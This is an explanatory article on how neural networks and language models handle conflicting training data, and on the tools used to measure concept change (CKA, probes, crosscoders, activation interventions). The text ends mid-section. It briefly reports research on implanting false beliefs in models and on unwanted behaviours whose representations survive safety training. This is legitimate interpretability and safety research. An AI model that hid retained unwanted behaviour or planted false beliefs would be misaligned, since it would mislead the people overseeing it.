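# How neural networks reorganise their internal concepts when new data conflicts with old

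## What conflicting data is and what a network can do with it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, it processes many examples, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are neural networks trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually then fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller, narrower dataset. This new data sometimes conflicts with the earlier data.

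Reference works listed Pluto as the ninth planet until August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that Pluto does not meet and reclassified it as a dwarf planet. A network trained on astronomy books printed in 1990 will therefore favour "planet" where books printed in 2010 have "dwarf planet". With enough training on the newer books, it will produce the new answer. It is much less clear whether this training will also change how the network represents Pluto's place among other bodies, the number of planets, or the concept of a planet itself. Developers use this kind of training to correct outdated facts and to remove unwanted behaviour, and for both purposes they need to know whether the network has lost the old answer or only stopped producing it.

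### Weights, representations and readout

A network consists of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the process for a language model. The model splits the prompt into tokens, and each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every token position. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces inside the network, written as a vector (a list of numbers). The readout is the later part of the network, which turns representations into outputs. The boundary between them depends on which layer a researcher chooses to examine.

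An internal concept is a stable direction, region or arrangement of representations that stands for something in the data. If the representations of Mercury, Mars and Neptune lie on one side of a boundary and those of comets on the other, the direction across that boundary can serve as the network's concept of "planet". Researchers look for such directions by training a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a property from the representations.

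Learning runs on a single number, the loss, which measures how far an output lies from its target. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and a gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A toy case shows what follows from this. Let *h* be the representation of an input and let the readout be a single vector *w*, so that the score *w·h* is 1 for a planet and 0 for anything else. If the loss is half the squared difference between the score and its target *y*, one gradient step on the readout is

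*w* ← *w* − *η*(*w·h* − *y*)*h*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the step size. For any other input, with representation *h′*, the same step changes the score by −*η*(*w·h* − *y*)(*h·h′*). The side effect is therefore proportional to the overlap *h·h′* between the two representations. Suppose that Pluto and Neptune have representations of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, and that both score 1. Training on Pluto alone until its score reaches 0 drags Neptune's score down to 0.2, although no training example mentioned Neptune. With an overlap of zero, Neptune would have kept its score.

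In a full network, the gradient step also adjusts the earlier weights, which produce *h*. Training can therefore lower Pluto's score by changing the readout, moving Pluto's representation, or both. The loss contains no term that favours either change.

Overlap is common in practice. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron (one unit of a network) may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the data, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem interference: a readout along one feature's direction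 also picks up overlapping features that are active on the same input. Networks can tolerate interference as long as most features are rarely active, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Updates are still not safe, because changing the weights for one input alters the scores of every input whose representation overlaps with it, as the toy case shows, whether or not the two ever occur together.

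### The first reports of catastrophic forgetting

In a 1989 experiment reviewed in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this side effect can be. They trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were down to 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of the old sums right. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in other networks, and the effect became known as catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

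French attributes this forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets these networks generalise. The first round of training finds one setting of the weights that suits the first set of sums. Training on the second set then moves the weights to a setting that suits the second, and nothing in the loss keeps them near settings that would suit both.

None of the new sums contradicted an old one. Two of them, 1+2 and 2+1, were in both sets with the same answers, yet McCloskey and Cohen found that even these were disrupted in the first rounds. Their second experiment used conflicting answers. It followed a study of human memory in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People lost the first pairs gradually, whereas the network lost them almost at once. When McCloskey and Cohen trained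 the network on both lists together, with an extra input that marked which list applied, it learned both. The network therefore had enough capacity for both lists, and it lost the first because it learned them one after the other.

### Four kinds of training data

Forgetting is thus no proof of contradiction, and it helps to separate four situations that the literature often runs together.

A new fact may not contradict any earlier one. For example, the spacecraft New Horizons flew past Pluto in July 2015, and nothing in a book from 1990 conflicts with that. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) calls such facts novel and distinguishes them from familiar facts, which the model has already learned, and dissonant facts, which contradict what it has learned.

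A new fact may also be dissonant, replacing an old one as "Pluto is a dwarf planet" replaces "Pluto is a planet". Clemente and colleagues taught GPT-2 and GPT-J, language models that are small by present standards, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. Novel facts often left the earlier ones in place, while dissonant facts destroyed much unrelated knowledge. The result for novel facts seems at odds with the addition experiment, but the networks of 1989 started with no other knowledge. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had first trained on random samples from a domain with a regular structure. Pretraining on ordinary text may well protect a language model in a similar way.

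A training set can contradict itself. If books from 1990 that call Pluto a planet are mixed with books from 2010 that call it a dwarf planet, neither answer comes before the other in training. When nothing in the text separates the two sources, a language model trained with the usual loss does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. If three sentences in four say "dwarf planet", that answer gets 75%. If the text does reveal the source, for instance through a date, the model can do better by tying each answer to its date.

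Finally, the later data may be narrower than the earlier data. Fine-tuning on books about Mercury and Venus contradicts nothing in the earlier books, but it still lowers the probability of whatever no longer appears. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The new sequences therefore introduced no new rules and contradicted none of the old ones. Even so, when half of the rules were kept, the share of deleted rules in the generated sequences fell from about one half to nearly zero.

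Conflicting data either gives a different answer to something the network has already learned, as when a fact is replaced, or contradicts other data in the same training set. Novel facts and narrowed data don't conflict in either way, but experiments with them are useful comparisons because they show how much a network changes without conflict.

### Four possible outcomes

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget addressed an older version of this question when he distinguished two ways a child's thinking responds to something new. *Piaget's Theory* (Piaget, 1976) defines assimilation as the integration of external elements into a structure that already exists or is still developing, and accommodation as any modification of that structure by the elements it takes in. An infant who sucks a thumb assimilates it to the sucking scheme, and accommodates by moving the mouth differently than at the breast.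 Piaget also gave the example of someone who extends a classification to new objects and ignores any properties that aren't criteria. Astronomers assimilate in this way when they enter a newly found body under an existing heading. In 2006, after finding Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, they accommodated by changing the criterion for a planet.

Piaget held that assimilation and accommodation always occur together, and the corresponding outcomes in a network can also occur together. But a network can also change its answer while the structure behind the old answer stays unchanged, so describing networks requires a third term.

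In suppression, the readout changes so that the network stops producing "planet" for Pluto, but Pluto's representation still lies among the planets.

In local overwriting, the network changes only what it has learned about Pluto. Pluto's representation moves away from those of the planets, but the network still gives nine as the number of planets.

A network can also keep both versions and use them under different conditions. It then calls Pluto a "planet" in the context of a 1990 textbook and a "dwarf planet" in that of a present-day one. Clemente and colleagues point out that people do this with Pluto too, remembering both classifications as well as when and why the change came.

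Restructuring is a change in how internal concepts are arranged relative to one another. For example, when restructuring follows the news that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet, the boundary of "planet" shifts, Pluto joins Eris and Ceres in a group of dwarf planets, and Neptune becomes the outermost planet.

The following table lists the observations expected from each outcome in its pure form, if the later training data covered only Pluto's classification.

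| Outcome | Is Pluto a planet? | How many planets are there? | Where Pluto's representation lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | No | Nine | Still among the planets |
| Local overwriting | No | Nine | Away from the planets; other bodies have not moved |
| Both versions kept | No today, yes in a 1990 setting | Eight today, nine in a 1990 setting | Depends on the setting |
| Restructuring | No | Eight | With Eris and Ceres, in a changed arrangement of all the bodies |

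The first question can distinguish the outcomes only if it specifies a date. The count of planets helps only if the later data did not state it, because a network that has read "there are eight planets" may have overwritten two separate facts. A better test of restructuring uses an object that the later data never mentioned, such as an invented round body that shares its orbit with many others. If the network classified this body as a planet before the update and classifies it as a dwarf planet afterwards, the criterion itself has probably changed.

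Suppression and local overwriting produce the same answers, so a researcher needs other tests to tell them apart. One is to train a probe for "planet" on the network's internal activations for the other bodies, then apply it to Pluto. Another is to retrain the network briefly on the old answer and measure how quickly it returns. Questions set in a past year also need care, because a restructured network may hold "astronomers once called Pluto a planet" as a historical fact, just as people do. To show that the network has kept the old version as a working alternative, a researcher would have to find that setting a question in 1990 also brings back the rest of the old arrangement, with nine planets and Pluto as the outermost.

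### What a correct new answer leaves open

Soon after the first reports of catastrophic forgetting, researchers found evidence that a network can retain knowledge that its answers no longer show. The early studies counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output was no longer close enough to the right one. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, which French calls a "savings" measure. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, which suggests that much of it was still in the weights. Later work found that some forgetting removes more of the stored knowledge, so the amount that survives varies between networks.

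Networks can recover their performance fully through different internal changes. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies*, trained small networks to recognise whether two images stood in the correct order, with the larger shapes on the right, and then reversed the rule. One part of each network assigned a number to each image, and another part held the expected difference between the two numbers. Some networks switched from measuring largeness to measuring smallness, so the old expectation of an increase was correct again. Others kept measuring largeness and reversed the expectation. In both cases, accuracy dropped to almost zero after the reversal and then recovered to nearly perfect, so accuracy alone could not show which change had occurred.

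A wrong answer is weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant knowledge. Laubrock tested whether six language models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Several answered poorly before the training that turns such models into assistants, even though probes could classify the statements as true or false almost perfectly from every model's internal representations.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. For a claim to rank near the top, a researcher must alter the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

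How a network handles conflicting data matters most in practice when developers train it to stop doing something. In the grammar experiment of Luo and colleagues, the models stopped using the deleted rules in their output early in fine-tuning, but the representations behind those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. The models could still interpret the deleted rules when they appeared in the preceding text. Luo and colleagues conclude that, after safety training, a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the representations that support it.

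## How changes in internal concepts are measured

To measure how an update changed a network's concepts, researchers run the same inputs through the network before and after the update and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, which gives two vectors per input. Comparing these number by number reveals little, because every number can change while the vectors for different inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Researchers therefore use measures that exclude some kinds of change, and the kinds excluded determine which of the four outcomes a measure can detect.

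### Distances between entities

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined what happens to related concepts when someone edits a single fact in a model's weights. They measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the representations of every pair of entities and collected these distances in a matrix, *D*₀ before the edit and *D*₁ after it. Their distortion score is

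*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Suppose that Mercury, Venus and Earth lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Mercury and Venus are 1 apart, Venus and Earth are 1 apart, and Mercury and Earth are 2 apart. Each distance appears twice in the matrix, so ‖*D*₀‖ = √12, or about 3.46. If Mercury and Venus swap places, Mercury's distance to Earth falls from 2 to 1 and Venus's rises from 1 to 2. The difference matrix has norm √4 = 2, which gives *R* ≈ 0.58. The three points still form the same shape, but *R* depends on which entity is at each point. Nishi and colleagues intended this, since two entities that swap places have changed their relations to the other entities.

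If the line is reflected instead, so that Mercury lies at 2 and Earth at 0, no distance changes and *R* = 0. Rotating or shifting the whole arrangement also gives zero, so Nishi and colleagues overstate when they write that a value of zero means every entity has kept its location. This property is useful for detecting restructuring, because none of these changes alters the relations between the entities. However, a readout fitted to the old positions may give different answers at the new ones, even when *R* = 0.

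Doubling all the distances gives *R* = 1, although again no relation has changed. Such growth does occur. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports larger activations in the chat version of the language model Gemma 2 2B than in the base version it was fine-tuned from. Rescaling *D*₁ to the norm of *D*₀ before comparing them is a simple precaution, and would bring the score of the doubled line down to 0.

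*R* can also stay small when one entity changes a lot. Nishi and colleagues used 2,048 entities in their main experiments. If all of them were one unit apart and one moved to two units from the rest, *R* would be √(2/2048), or about 0.03. A researcher could therefore easily miss local overwriting without examining the edited entity's own row of the matrix.

A high *R* score also doesn't show whether the new arrangement makes sense. *R* rises whether Pluto joins Eris and Ceres in an orderly new group or the representations become jumbled. To distinguish these cases, Nishi and colleagues drew the representations in two dimensions with Isomap, a method that preserves distances along a curved surface and so keeps rings recognisable. To make the pictures of edited models clearer, they first used the models' outputs to adjust Isomap's input, so these pictures are not fully independent evidence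 about the representations.

### Centred kernel alignment

The most common similarity score in this field has the rescaling built in. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing layers and networks. Let *X* be a table with one row per input and one column per unit, recorded before the update, and let *Y* be the same table afterwards. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

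CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's similarity before the update (the dot product of its two vectors) times its similarity afterwards. CKA is 1 when the two sets of similarities are proportional and 0 when no unit in one table correlates with any unit in the other.

The centred positions of the three planets are −1, 0 and 1 before the exchange and 0, −1 and 1 after it. Multiplying each planet's position before by its position after and adding the products gives 1. The squares in each set sum to 2, so CKA = 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25. If the change had only reflected the line or doubled its distances, CKA would be 1.

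CKA is unaffected by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but it changes when one direction is stretched more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately, because an index unaffected by any invertible linear map would give the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs, however different they were. *POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to judge whether a network has unlearned something, treats the invariances as an advantage, because training noise can rotate or rescale a representation without changing its content.

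*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating a layer's activations leaves their centred kernel alignment (CKA) with the original activations at 1 but typically ruins performance, because the next layers were trained on the original orientation. Representations with a high CKA can therefore produce very different behaviour.

CKA can also be low when behaviour is unchanged. Davari et al. (2023) showed this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* by altering representations in ways that changed the score but had little effect on what the models did. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which researchers took two identical representations and moved a single input in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable. This happens because CKA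 gives more weight to directions with more variance, and one point far from the rest can supply nearly all the variance. Training can lower CKA through the same weakness. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained to have low CKA with one another did so while their outputs stayed very similar.

Small samples can instead raise the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that with few inputs and many dimensions, the usual estimate of CKA is high even for pairs of random matrices. Studies of internal concepts often use data of this shape. If each of the twelve months were represented by a random vector of 4,096 numbers, two unrelated sets of these vectors would score about 0.997. Random vectors in so many dimensions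 are nearly perpendicular, so in both sets each month is similar only to itself, and the two sets of similarities look alike.

In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) trace the upward bias in the underlying sums to terms that compare an input with itself or, where the recorded units are only a sample, a unit with itself. Dropping these terms reduces the bias in CKA, but they prove that no estimator can remove it completely. They also study a related distance that has an unbiased estimator. This distance omits CKA's normalisation, so it again responds to uniform growth. It is proportional to the difference between two centred matrices of squared distances, which makes it closely related to the numerator of *R*.

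*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.9, even when well estimated, does not mean that 90% of a concept has survived. The values become useful when compared with a baseline, such as the CKA after an equally long update on facts that do not conflict with what the network has already learned.

### Overlap between inputs that mean the same

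*R* and CKA describe a whole arrangement of representations, whereas Luo and colleagues' overlap score, *q*ᴿ, tests only whether the network still gives two expressions of the same thing the same representation. A network trained on "car" and "automobile", then further trained only on texts with "car", may stop producing "automobile" but still represent the two words alike.

In the artificial grammar of Luo and colleagues, each hidden symbol has several interchangeable expansions, so it is known exactly which sequences are equivalent. The measurement starts with a sequence *x* that uses only the rules kept in fine-tuning. A replacement, written *R* but unrelated to the distortion score, swaps one expansion for a deleted one of the same symbol and leaves the meaning of every other part alone. The network processes both sequences, and the researchers record its representation at the second-to-last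 token, from which it predicts the last. They then standardise each of the *d* coordinates, subtracting its mean over the unaltered sequences and dividing by its standard deviation, and compute

*q*ᴿ = (1/*d*) · E[*ĥ*(*x*) · *ĥ*(*Rx*)],

where *ĥ* is the standardised representation and E is the average over sequences and replacements.

Standardising gives each coordinate an average square of 1, so *q*ᴿ is 1 when both versions always produce the same representation. It would be near 0 for unrelated sequences, but *x* and *Rx* share most of their content. Luo and colleagues therefore set a more realistic lower mark by replacing the symbol itself with a different one, as if "boat" had replaced "car", and they call the resulting overlap the symbol reference. If *q*ᴿ falls from 1 towards this value, the network has begun to represent the deleted expression as something else.

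Both representations come from the same version of the network, so *q*ᴿ cannot detect a change that moves them together. If "car" and "automobile" both drifted towards "boat", *q*ᴿ would stay near 1 but the symbol reference would rise. The gap between the two is therefore more informative than *q*ᴿ alone. A fall in *q*ᴿ does not always indicate damage. For example, an update that reclassifies Pluto should separate Pluto from Neptune in contexts where only their class matters.

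The score needs pairs of inputs that are known to be equivalent, which ordinary text rarely contains. Luo and colleagues instead compared coherent sentences with shuffled copies of them, using a model trained on English and French. In this comparison, high similarity is a bad sign because it suggests that the model no longer encodes what makes the sentence coherent.

### Probes for truth

The usual truth probe computes *v·h* + *b*, where *h* is the network's representation of a statement, and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. Training sets the vector *v* and the number *b* using statements already known to be true or false.

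In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted claims in language models, for example that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and then used truth probes on the models. They trained each probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, none of which included the implanted claims, using activations from layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B. They checked the probe on other collections of simple statements. They then gave it both the implanted answer and the original one, and counted a success only if it classified the implanted answer as true and the original as false.

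This measurement shows which side of an ordinary true–false boundary the new claim falls on, but not that the weights have changed. Slocum and colleagues produced the same reversal for most kinds of claim with a persuasive prompt, which does not change the weights.

Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe is a stricter test, because it looks for a feature that separates implanted falsehoods from truths even when the ordinary probe classifies both as true. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained a linear probe on statements about 59 of these 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. Holding one topic out is essential because, with thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate almost any small set of statements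 by chance features. The implanted truths serve as a control, since a probe that merely detected implantation would misclassify them.

If the adversarial probe fails, it has found no feature shared by the implanted falsehoods that lets a linear classifier recognise them on a new topic. Success does not show that the model disbelieves the claims. Slocum and colleagues inspected one such probe and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The probe may have exploited the wording of the documents they had used to implant the claims, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

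In the toy network with a single readout vector *w*, a probe can find a property that the network does not use. Suppose planets and comets differ along a direction *u* perpendicular to *w*, so that *w·u* = 0. A probe can then separate them perfectly, but moving a representation *h* along *u* never changes the score *w·h*. A probe may also detect something that accompanies the property, such as size instead of planethood. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that representations with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often differed widely in accuracy on unfamiliar data.

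Luo and colleagues tested whether the network used an internal concept by giving it text that contained deleted rules and measuring how well it predicted a continuation that followed the kept rules. A low loss is evidence that the network uses the concept, which a successful probe alone does not provide.

When a probe trained before the update fails afterwards, the information may still be there. Suppose planets lie at (1, 0) and other bodies at (−1, 0), and the update rotates the plane by 90 degrees, moving them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe along the first axis now gives 0 for both groups, while a newly trained one separates them perfectly. If the readout has rotated as well, the network's answers don't change, because rotating both *w* and *h* leaves *w·h* the same. *R* remains 0 and CKA remains 1.

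If a probe trained on the original network fails on the updated one, researchers should train a second probe on the updated network. If the second probe succeeds, the property has moved to a different direction. If it also fails, the property is no longer linearly readable at that layer, though another layer may still hold it. For this reason, Luo and colleagues trained probes at every layer and reported the best result. They also found that slow relearning is weak evidence of loss, because the time needed to restore the deleted rules began to grow while their probe was still almost perfect.

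### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Model diffing with learned dictionaries compares two models without a list of properties chosen in advance, whereas probes find only properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its units, called latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Dictionaries trained separately on the two models would be hard to match, so in 2024 Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both.

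For an input *x*, the crosscoder uses the activations of both models to compute a shared strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ 0 for each latent *j*. Each latent has a direction *b*ⱼ for the base model and a separate direction *c*ⱼ for the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder reconstructs the base model's activation as Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ and the fine-tuned model's as Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*c*ⱼ, plus a constant vector for each. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty, *λ* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(‖*b*ⱼ‖ + ‖*c*ⱼ‖), which favours using few latents (*λ* sets its weight).

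A concept that exists only in the fine-tuned model needs no direction in the base model, so its *b*ⱼ should shrink to nothing. Minder and colleagues classify latents with the relative norm difference

Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖*c*ⱼ‖ − ‖*b*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*c*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖)].

A latent counts as new in the fine-tuned model if Δⱼ is between 0.9 and 1, as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to the base model if it is at most 0.1. For example, a latent whose lengths are 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the base model has a Δⱼ of 0.975, so it counts as new. Because the formula uses only lengths, a concept whose direction has changed can still count as shared.

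Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can make old concepts look new in two ways. The first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent has strength 1 and the concept contributes a vector of length *a* to the base activation. Giving *b*ⱼ a length *s* produces a loss of (*a* − *s*)² + *λs*, which is lowest at *s* = *a* − *λ*/2. If *a* is smaller than *λ*/2, the best length is zero, and the concept disappears from the base model's dictionary even though the base model's activations still contain it.

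The other artefact, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into two latents, one for each model. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2*λf*. Two separate latents with the same strength incur *λf* each, so the total is the same. The crosscoder may therefore record one old concept as a loss from the base model and a gain in the fine-tuned one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

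To detect both artefacts, they calculated how strongly the direction *c*ⱼ of each supposedly new latent should be scaled to explain the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding scale for the fine-tuned model. The ratio is near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one equally present in both models. They also calculated it separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where shrunken concepts end up, and for the part it had reconstructed, where decoupled concepts end up. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that the standard crosscoder classed as new failed these checks.

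A variant called BatchTopK largely avoided the problem. It keeps only the most active latents in each batch and doesn't penalize the lengths of the directions. A crosscoder still lists concepts without describing how they are arranged. For example, if Pluto moved from one existing group to another, both groups could remain shared latents.

### Interventions on activations

To test whether a network uses a representation, a researcher changes it during a run and observes the output. Let *u* be a unit vector found by a probe or crosscoder. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·u*)*u* removes the component along *u*, and adding a multiple of *u* strengthens it. The later layers then compute an answer from the altered vector. If the answer changes much more than it does after equally large changes along random directions, the network uses something along *u*. The answer does not change if *u* is perpendicular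 to the readout *w*, however well the probe performed.

Minder and colleagues tested their latents causally by measuring how much of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions the latents could close. With BatchTopK, the latents marked as new by the relative norm difference were also the ones that mattered for the predictions. With the standard crosscoder, the relative norm difference did not reliably pick out the latents that mattered, and finding them required the scaling check.

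Exchanging activations between versions of a network can help distinguish suppression from overwriting. Suppose the updated network calls Pluto a dwarf planet. The researcher takes Pluto's representation from this network and passes it to the later layers of the old one. If the old layers still produce "planet", the representation supports the old answer, and the change is in the updated network's later layers. If they don't, Pluto's representation may have moved away from those of the planets, or the whole representation space may have rotated. To help rule out rotation, the researcher can fit a linear map between the two versions on inputs unrelated to Pluto and apply it before the exchange. This is a form of model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* reports that a stitched network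 can perform well even when CKA drops considerably, which is another reason not to infer function from similarity alone.

Interventions can also give misleading results. A large change may produce activations unlike any seen in training, and the network's output may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept. If the change is small, it may have no effect because another part of the network carries the same information. Editing the weights is a less direct test than changing the activations. Nishi and colleagues varied how far an edit would move an entity. They describe this as approximating an intervention on the arrangement and do not claim proof. Such an edit can also affect the answers in ways that *R* does not measure.

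### Which outcomes each instrument can distinguish

To detect whether a network has kept two versions of a concept side by side, researchers must run any of these methods once for each setting, for example with questions set in 1990 and again with questions set in the present. The table assumes they have done this where it matters.

| Instrument | What it can distinguish | What it leaves unresolved |
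|---|---|---|
| Distortion score *R* | A changed arrangement from suppression, in which the arrangement stays the same | Orderly restructuring from damage or uniform growth; overwriting of one entity among many |
| Linear CKA | A changed arrangement from one that has only rotated or grown | Restructuring from the effect of one outlying input; real similarity from small-sample bias |
| Overlap *q*ᴿ with its reference | Suppression (near 1) from a lost or changed equivalence (near the reference) | Restructuring that moves both expressions together |
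| Standard truth probe | Suppression (the new claim still reads as false) from a changed representation (it reads as true) | Local overwriting from restructuring; a property in use from one that is only readable |
| Adversarial probe | Implanted claims that resemble ordinary truths from those that carry a common mark | Disbelief from traces of the training documents |
| Crosscoder with scaling check | Added or lost concepts from retained ones | Suppression from a rearrangement of retained concepts |
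| Intervention or exchange of activations | A representation in use from one that is only readable; suppression from overwriting | Local overwriting from restructuring, unless the test includes related entities |

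## Simple models of learning, and people given the same tasks

The measures above show what an update changed, but not why training changes the representation in one network and only the readout in another. For a few very small models, researchers can work this out exactly by solving the equations that govern learning.

Most theories of learning predict that a learner revises an expectation more when an observation contradicts it more strongly. In several experiments, people did so only up to a point, and revised their expectations less when the contradiction became extreme. Some psychologists attribute this to a separate mechanism that protects beliefs by discounting the new information. Barak and Loewenstein built a simple model to investigate whether ordinary gradient learning could produce the same resistance without such a mechanism.

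### A race between two changes

Their networks learned the ordering task mentioned earlier, in which the larger shapes belong on the right until the rule reverses. An encoder assigns a number *Z* to each image, and Δ*Z* is the right image's number minus the left image's. A single adjustable number *θ* holds the difference that the network expects. The loss for a pair of images is

*L* = (Δ*Z* − *θ*)²,

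so training pulls the represented difference and the expected difference together. When the rule reverses, Δ*Z* changes sign at once because the images have swapped places, but *θ* keeps its old sign. Either of the two changes described earlier removes the mismatch: the network can reverse *θ*, or its encoder can switch to measuring smallness, which turns Δ*Z* back.

To explain which change occurs, Barak and Loewenstein replaced each image with a single number *x*, the size of its shapes, and the encoder with a single weight *w*₁, so that *Z* = *w*₁*x*. If the sizes in a pair differ by *α*, then Δ*Z* = *w*₁*α*. Apart from a constant factor, gradient descent in very small steps follows

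d*w*₁/d*t* = −*α*(*w*₁*α* − *θ*)

d*θ*/d*t* = *w*₁*α* − *θ*.

Multiplying the first equation by *α* gives the speed of Δ*Z* itself:

dΔ*Z*/d*t* = −*α*²(Δ*Z* − *θ*)

d*θ*/d*t* = Δ*Z* − *θ*.

The two numbers move towards each other, but Δ*Z* moves *α*² times as fast as *θ*. One factor of *α* comes in because a larger size difference produces a larger gradient on *w*₁. The other comes in because the same change in *w*₁ has a larger effect on Δ*Z*.

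These equations also imply that the sum Δ*Z* + *α*²*θ* stays constant, because the changes in its two terms cancel. Training stops when Δ*Z* and *θ* are equal, and the only common value that leaves the sum unchanged is

(*α*²*θ*(0) + Δ*Z*(0)) / (*α*² + 1),

where *θ*(0) and Δ*Z*(0) are the values just after the reversal. Suppose that *θ*(0) = 1 and Δ*Z*(0) = −1. With *α* = 0.5, the two numbers meet at −0.75/1.25 = −0.6. The expectation has flipped, and the encoder still measures largeness. With *α* = 2, they meet at 3/5 = 0.6, so the expectation has kept its sign and the representation has flipped. The dividing point is *α* = 1, where they meet at zero.

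A network can bring this loss to zero by giving every image the same number and setting *θ* to 0. To prevent this, Barak and Loewenstein added a penalty, *c*(Δ*Z*² + *θ*² − *r*²)², where *c* sets its strength and *r* fixes the size of Δ*Z* and *θ*. With *r*² = 2, the only stable end states are Δ*Z* = *θ* = 1 and Δ*Z* = *θ* = −1. If the penalty is weak, the race first determines the sign of both numbers, and the penalty then moves them from −0.6 to −1 or from 0.6 to 1.

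The new rule need not be as strong as the old one. Suppose the sizes first differ by *α*₁ and then, after the reversal, by *α*₂ in the other direction. The first stage ends with *w*₁*α*₁ = 1, so *w*₁ = 1/*α*₁ and the reversal puts Δ*Z* at −*α*₂/*α*₁. With *θ*(0) = 1, the two numbers meet at

(*α*₂² − *α*₂/*α*₁) / (*α*₂² + 1),

which is positive exactly when *α*₁*α*₂ > 1. The representation therefore flips when the product of the two rules is greater than 1, and the expectation flips when it is smaller. A strong old rule can make up for a weak new one. If *α*₁ = 4 and *α*₂ = 0.5, Δ*Z* starts at only −0.125 and the numbers meet at 0.1. The representation flips even though it moves at a quarter of the speed of the expectation, because it has much less far to go.

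### The same race in image networks

Barak and Loewenstein analysed this simple model to explain what they had observed in networks that had to find the relevant feature in pictures. The encoder in those networks had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a linear layer that reduced the result to one number. Each network trained on 160 pairs of images under the old rule and 160 more under the reversed rule. In these experiments *α* was a fraction of the largest possible size difference, so it could not exceed 1.

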